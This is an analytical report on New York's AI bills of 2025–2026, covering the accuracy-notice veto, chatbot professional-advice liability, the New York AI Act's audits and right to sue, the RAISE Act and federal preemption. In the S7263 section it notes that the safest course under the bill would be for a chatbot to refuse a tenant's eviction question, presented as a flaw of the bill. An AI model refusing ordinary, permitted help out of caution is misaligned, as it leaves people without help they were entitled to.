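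Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, 2026. She said it took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, which raised constitutional and practical problems. American Fintech Council's *NY* (2026), another veto request, had also called the notice "one-size-fits-all", but the phrase is too common to be strong evidence that the request influenced her. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied her on the bill, according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

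Her concern about art is reasonable, since it makes little sense to tell someone drawing a dragon that the picture may be inaccurate. But it is easy to overstate, because the notice belonged on the software's screen and a studio would not have had to put it in a film. ChatGPT already displays such a warning, while Grok, the chatbot on X, has one in its terms of service but not on the screen where people type. Vanel told Campbell he thought he had worked with the industry on language flexible enough for different platforms. He hoped that he and Hochul agreed some disclosure was needed and could negotiate the details in 2027.

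### Chatbots that act as doctors or lawyers

S7263 would make whoever owns, operates or deploys a chatbot liable for harm caused by advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Injured users could sue for their actual losses, plus costs and attorneys' fees if the violation was willful, according to the law firm Dechert. The company would have to tell users they were dealing with AI, but the notice would not protect it from liability.

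In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), Gonzalez argued that a person who poses as a doctor and makes someone sick faces criminal charges, and that chatbots should be held to the same standard. A New York State Bar Association committee backed her in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), though the committee does not speak for the whole association.

The Bloomberg Government opinion article *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepted that a chatbot inventing a bar number is a real problem but said the bill reached much further. That criticism is fair, because liability depends on the advice, whether or not the chatbot claims a license. If a tenant asks how to answer an eviction notice, a chatbot that says plainly it isn't a lawyer could still expose its owner to a lawsuit. The safest course would be for the chatbot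 to refuse, even if the tenant cannot afford a lawyer. Gonzalez's side can reply that a disclaimer doesn't help a tenant who loses a home over bad advice. A bill limited to false claims of a license would better fit her comparison with fake doctors.

The committee approved S7263 in 2025 and 2026, but both times the bill stalled after reaching the Senate's voting calendar. It went to the Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and will expire at the end of the year. From January, the law on minors will bar chatbots from claiming a professional relationship with anyone the company has not confirmed is an adult, but it does not give anyone a right to sue over bad advice.

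### Why Hochul signed one bill and vetoed another

Hochul presented the chatbot law as protection for children, calling herself "New York's mom Governor". That fits the toy ban and the warning labels for young social media users that she signed in December 2025, which Ha (2025) described in *NY Governor Hochul signs bill requiring warning labels on 'addictive' social media*. But she has also approved disclosures meant for adults, such as the reminders from companion chatbots and a law requiring advertisers to reveal AI-made performers (New York Law Journal, 2025). Those laws also make it hard to believe that compelled speech alone explains the veto, as does the fact that a ban on flattery or opinions restricts speech more than a short notice does.

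The breadth of the vetoed bill, A3411-B, is a better explanation, but only a partial one, because the chatbot law also covers almost every general assistant and requires far more of it. A3411-B did cover image, music and video tools that don't hold conversations, where a notice about accuracy makes least sense. Enforcement explains less, since neither bill let individuals sue, although the chatbot law put the attorney general in charge of enforcement and A3411-B named no enforcer.

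Politics probably influenced Hochul too, though the evidence is circumstantial. The attorney general and a well-known children's group supported the chatbot law, and Hochul signed it during a campaign in which she promised to rein in large technology companies. The accuracy bill reached her after the election, and film and technology companies lobbied against it.

Hochul could have asked for a chapter amendment, as she did for at least five other bills in the same batch of 61 (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). A revised bill could allow spoken notices, cap the penalty and cover only systems that answer factual questions. Those changes would meet most of her published objections, but not the trade groups' argument that the state cannot require the notice at all.

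## Broader rules for AI companies and the dispute over federal law

Gonzalez's New York AI Act, S1169, is broader than the deepfake and chatbot laws, which deal with particular products. It would regulate companies' use of any AI system to help make certain types of decisions, such as who gets a job or an apartment. The Senate passed the bill in June 2025 and again in June 2026, but the Assembly has not. Between the two votes, the bill lost a provision that Gonzalez had promised to fight for, which would have given people harmed by an AI system a general right to sue.

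### What the New York AI Act would require

Gonzalez introduced the bill in January 2025 and last amended it in May 2026. The amended text, New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025), covers decisions that significantly affect a person's access to any of the following, or its cost or terms:

- jobs, including pay, promotion and dismissal
- education and training, including admissions and financial aid
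- housing
- adoption, reproductive services and child-protection assessments
- health care and health insurance, except radiology
- loans and other financial services
- legal services

An AI system is "high-risk" if it is a substantial factor in one of these decisions. Anything "capable of altering the outcome" counts as a substantial factor, so a company could not avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

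Developers, which train AI systems or substantially change them, would have different duties from deployers, which use them. A landlord who screens tenants with AI software, for example, would be a deployer and would have to tell applicants at the start that AI will help decide. A trained person with authority to change the result would have to review every decision, and the landlord would have ten days to tell the applicant that AI was used in the decision. A rejected applicant could appeal to a human and expect an answer within 45 days, or 90 if the landlord needed an extension, though the apartment would probably be rented to someone else by then.

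The software's developer would have to describe its training data and intended uses, and give the landlord enough information to comply. Both would need a written program for managing the risk of discrimination, and both would have to submit reports to the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers would need an audit every year, while deployers, such as the landlord, would need one within six months of starting to use a system, another a year later, and then one every two years.

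The bill would require private landlords to give applicants a human review and an appeal, but it exempts state agencies, local governments and public universities. Hochul's amendments removed the LOADinG Act's review requirements, so neither measure would require a state housing agency to offer a human review or an appeal. Gonzalez had wanted government to meet a high standard before it regulated anyone else.

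### What witnesses told the January 2026 hearing

*Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) summarizes testimony from 20 witnesses. Thirteen supported the bill or its principles: two union officials, four researchers and auditors, three consumer and civil-liberties advocates, and four community representatives. Four trade groups, the Partnership for New York City and a hospital association objected to large parts of the bill. Zillow's witness took no formal position. Gonzalez presented the panel of researchers and auditors as a rebuttal to industry, so these counts reflect her choice of witnesses more than opinion in the state.

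Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP gave an example from working on a jobs program for low-income communities. Because some applicants had been late for work, the program's software began favoring people who lived near the office. That screened out residents of Queens and the Bronx, although communities like theirs made up 90 percent of the people the program was meant to help. Nobody had intended to discriminate, and rejected applicants would have had no way to find out why they were turned down.

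Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, described a hospital patient who lost her opioid prescription and then her doctor because a database had mixed up her records with her dog's and flagged her as an addiction risk. The case involved an error rather than discrimination, so it supports the bill's rules on notice and appeals more than its audits for bias.

Odetty Tineo of District Council 37, a municipal union, cited an audit of a tool that New York City's child welfare agency used to choose families for investigation. The tool relied on data more than a decade old and on factors that stood in for race and income. The current bill exempts local government, so it would not cover this tool.

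The trade groups Tech:NYC and TechNet argued that existing law already prohibits discrimination by software. Tech:NYC proposed paying the attorney general to test AI systems with fictitious applicants, as fair-housing groups test landlords. Senator Michelle Hinchey thought industry was contradicting itself by calling state law adequate while asking for a national standard. But a company can consistently accept a state's general discrimination law and want any new AI-specific rules to be national.

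According to Gonzalez's summary of the testimony, academic, advocate and community witnesses replied that existing law falls short, partly because victims must prove intent. The claim about intent is too broad, since a discriminatory effect can be enough under fair-housing law, as Senator Julia Salazar pointed out at the hearing. The advocates' better argument is that people cannot use their rights against a biased system if they don't know that one rejected them. Tech:NYC's tests would find bias only in the systems that the state chose to examine.

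Alex Peña of the Partnership for New York City argued that well-designed software may discriminate less than the people it replaces, because human bias often leaves no record, while a company can document what an AI system does and correct it. But outsiders can check that claim only if somebody tests the software. When Gonzalez asked Peña at what point regulation would become appropriate, he did not say.

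### Whether audits would work

Industry witnesses said the state could not require AI audits because there were no settled standards and too few qualified auditors. Danny Manimbo of Schellman, an auditing firm, replied that his firm already certified companies under ISO 42001, an international standard published in 2023. He put the cost at $20,000 to $50,000 in the first year and near the bottom of that range in the next two. Gonzalez called this reasonable for systems that can change someone's life. In its memo *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)*, the Business Council of New York State disagreed on behalf of smaller firms. A few lines after quoting Schellman's prices, the council claimed that no accredited auditors existed.

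The critics were closer to the truth about standards. ISO 42001 sets out how a company should manage AI, including who is responsible and how it monitors risks, but does not govern the system's results. Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, who supported the bill, said auditors could not use any existing framework to decide whether an algorithm should pass or fail. She wanted New York to write its own framework.

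Gonzalez's amended bill accepts a satisfactory ISO 42001 audit in place of the audit the bill otherwise requires. This would let companies use one certification in several places, but a landlord could meet the requirement without any outsider testing whether the screening software was accurate or biased.

The bill also bars a company from hiring an auditor that has done any work for it in the past twelve months. A developer that needs an audit every year might have to keep changing firms. That would complicate ISO certification, because the original auditor usually returns for follow-up reviews. A company may use its own employees if an outside audit would cost more than one percent of its market value. At $50,000 an audit, this exception would cover companies worth less than $5 million.

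### The right to sue

In early 2025 Gonzalez told Pluribus News that people should be able to sue any company whose AI discriminated against them or seriously harmed them. Legislators in other states had mostly avoided such provisions because the industry fights them hard. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the right to sue essential to enforcement. An attorney general has limited staff and can decline a case that a person who has lost a job or home would have a direct reason to bring.

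The version the Senate passed in 2025, also titled *New York artificial intelligence act* (New York State Senate, 2025), combined this right with an unusual presumption. If a company asked a court to dismiss a case, the court would have to presume that the AI system broke the law and caused the harm. The company could overcome this presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence", and an audit alone would not be enough.

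The Business Council of New York State called this "guilty until proven innocent". That was an exaggeration, because the presumption applied to motions to dismiss and not to the final verdict. But Peña's narrower complaint, that it would pressure companies to settle, was fair. A small firm can spend a great deal defending against a weak case that survives an early motion, even if the firm would have won at trial.

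The Business Council's example was a Long Island Dairy Queen sued for $6 million for paying workers every two weeks when the law required weekly pay. The owners settled for $450,000, of which $305,000 went to lawyers and fees, while workers paid every two weeks got less than $200 each. The case shows how a badly designed right to sue can mainly benefit lawyers. It is less relevant to S1169, which offered compensation for actual harm and awarded legal fees to "the prevailing party". Read literally, that wording would have made people who sued and lost pay the company's legal fees. This would have discouraged frivolous suits, but also deterred people with good cases and little money.

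The 2026 version dropped the general right to sue, along with several other provisions that witnesses had criticized.

| Subject | Passed in 2025 (S1169-A) | Passed in 2026 (S1169-B) |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Attorney general or anyone harmed by a violation | Mainly the attorney general |
| Notice that AI will be used | Five business days before the decision | At the start of dealings with the person |
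| Human involvement | If the person opts out of AI or appeals | Review of every decision, plus appeals |
| Audits | Independent auditor | ISO 42001 accepted; in-house audits allowed if outside ones cost too much |
| Reports and audits | In a public database | Filed with the state; no public database |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $20,000 | $25,000 for developers, $10,000 for deployers |
| Law enforcement decisions | On the list of covered decisions | Removed |

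Not every change helped business. Tech:NYC had complained that human review of every appeal would cost small companies too much, but the new text requires human review of every decision. An employer that uses AI to reject 5,000 applicants would apparently need a trained person to review all 5,000 decisions, which would remove much of the reason for using the software.

Some victims of AI discrimination could probably still sue. The bill would make it a violation of the state's Human Rights Law to neglect a foreseeable risk of such discrimination, and that law already lets victims go to court. A tenant rejected by biased software might therefore have a case, although the special presumption would now help only the attorney general. A patient harmed by an error that involved no discrimination, like the one whose records were confused with her dog's, could not sue under the bill.

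### Two Senate votes and none in the Assembly

Gonzalez's committee did not vote on the bill in 2025. The Rules Committee took it over on June 12, and the full Senate passed it the same day. It then went to the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee and died there in January 2026. Gonzalez's committee approved it that May and sent it to the Finance Committee. Rules took it from Finance on June 3, and the Senate passed it again that day. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems* indicates that the votes were 51–8 in 2025 and 48–13 in 2026, so giving up the right to sue did not win more votes in the Senate.

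It did not win the Assembly's agreement either. In June, the description of the Assembly's version, sponsored by Michaelle Solages, still included private lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S01169*. The houses would have had to settle that difference before either text could reach Hochul. S1169 expires at the end of December.

### The May 2025 package and the RAISE Act

S1169 was the main bill in a package that Gonzalez and her colleagues promoted in May 2025. The New York State Senate's announcement, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (2025), referred to seven bills but gave eight bill numbers. Its detailed list left out S6471, on landlords' use of automated tools, and misprinted S6751 as S6571.

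| Bill and sponsor | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| S1169, Gonzalez | High-risk decisions by companies | Passed the Senate twice, but not the Assembly |
| S7263, Gonzalez | Chatbots that act as licensed professionals | Stalled before a Senate vote |
| S7599, Gonzalez | Automated decisions by government | Signed in December 2025; mostly repealed in February 2026 |
| S6953, Gounardes | Safety of the most advanced AI models (the RAISE Act) | Signed in December 2025, then weakened |

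The package included the landlord bill from Senator Cordell Cleare, an antitrust bill from Michael Gianaris, Hinchey's bill to make businesses assess AI's effects on their workers, and Lea Webb's bill to deny film tax credits to productions that displace workers with AI. *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, MultiState's summary of the 2026 session, includes none of these four bills.

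Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate and Alex Bores in the Assembly. It required developers of the most powerful models to write safety plans and take steps against disasters such as the use of AI to release biological or nuclear weapons. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* reports that Bores narrowed the bill after California's governor vetoed a similar one, and that he said it mostly required what large AI companies had already promised to do. Gonzalez's committee had the bill from March 2025, and the sponsors amended it there twice in June. The Rules Committee then took over the bill without a vote by Gonzalez's committee, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*.

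Hochul signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to a weaker California law, according to Route Fifty's *New York lawmakers are ready to try regulating the AI industry again* (2026). PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* summarizes the amending bill, which creates an AI safety office in the Department of Financial Services from January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but individuals cannot sue. The 2026 follow-up, RAISE Act 2.0, is S10731.

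S1169-B excuses some developers from writing a separate program against discrimination, in a clause that appears to refer to the RAISE Act. If so, the clause is a poor fit, because a plan for preventing catastrophes need not address biased hiring software.

### Reports on jobs and a pause on data centers

Hinchey pressed industry witnesses about layoffs at the January hearing, then called on the legislature to pass the AI Labor Information Act, S8706. The Assembly and Senate both passed it in the first week of June 2026. The act would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to estimate each year how many jobs they had cut, added or left unfilled because of AI. Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026) counts only employees based in New York, while the law firm Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes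 AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026) describes any firm of that size doing business in the state. MultiState reported in June that Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the session's bills.

Forecasts presented at the hearing show why legislators want better data. Alex Alonso of the Society for Human Resource Management said AI could eliminate about 22 million American jobs within ten years, but that costs, regulation and customers' preference for people might limit the losses to 8.8 million. Company reports would help only if employers could tell which losses AI had caused. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, said chief executives who announced large AI-related cuts had later quietly scaled them back.

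The dispute over the legislature's moratorium on large data centers is about how much to pause. Gonzalez made the moratorium a theme of her AI events at the Capitol in May, the New York State Senate reported. Hochul accepts the idea of a pause and ordered one herself, but the bill's lower threshold would cover many smaller projects. She can also withdraw her order at any time, while ending the bill's pause early would require another law. Hochul had not signed the bill by November 10.

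### One national rule or many state ones

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with an exception for laws that removed legal obstacles to AI or helped to streamline its development. Gonzalez was one of 55 legislators who signed a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to remove the ban, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and 50+ New York State Legislators Sign Letter* (2025). The U.S. Senate voted 99–1 that July to take the ban out of the budget bill.

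President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also called for a federal law to replace many of them, but proposed leaving child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI to the states. Congress has not passed such a law. If it did so on those terms, much of what Gonzalez has worked on would survive, but S1169 and the RAISE Act would be the most at risk of being replaced.

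Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI, and the law became a prime target for the Trump administration. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* explains that the legislature has since narrowed the law and exempted many industries, and that it is now due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Like S1169-B, the Colorado law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

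The case for a national rule is strongest for the most advanced models. A developer sells the same model in every state, and the disasters that the RAISE Act is meant to prevent would cross state borders. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that a new office in Albany cannot match. For ordinary business software, the argument is mainly about cost, because a firm hiring in 20 states might need 20 sets of notices, audits and reports.

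State rules make more sense for jobs, housing and credit. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the January hearing that states already regulate these areas and that companies already follow state requirements alongside national ones. Williams compared AI rules to the fifty sets of tax and zoning laws that businesses already handle. States can also learn from each other's mistakes, as New York could from Colorado's. A ban on state laws with no federal standard to replace them would simplify the rules but leave people with less protection.

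Without an act of Congress, the Justice Department would have to convince a court that a state AI law conflicts with an existing federal law or the Constitution. One likely argument is that the law burdens interstate trade too heavily. That argument would be hard to win against S1169, which covers companies that do business in New York or aim products at its residents. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states.

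Congress has more freedom. It could set a national minimum and let states go further, as it has done in much of employment law, or it could bar states from going beyond the federal rule. It would also have to say whether a ban on state "AI laws" covers general laws on discrimination and injury when a computer makes the decision. If the ban did cover them, the existing protections that industry witnesses told Gonzalez were sufficient might no longer apply.
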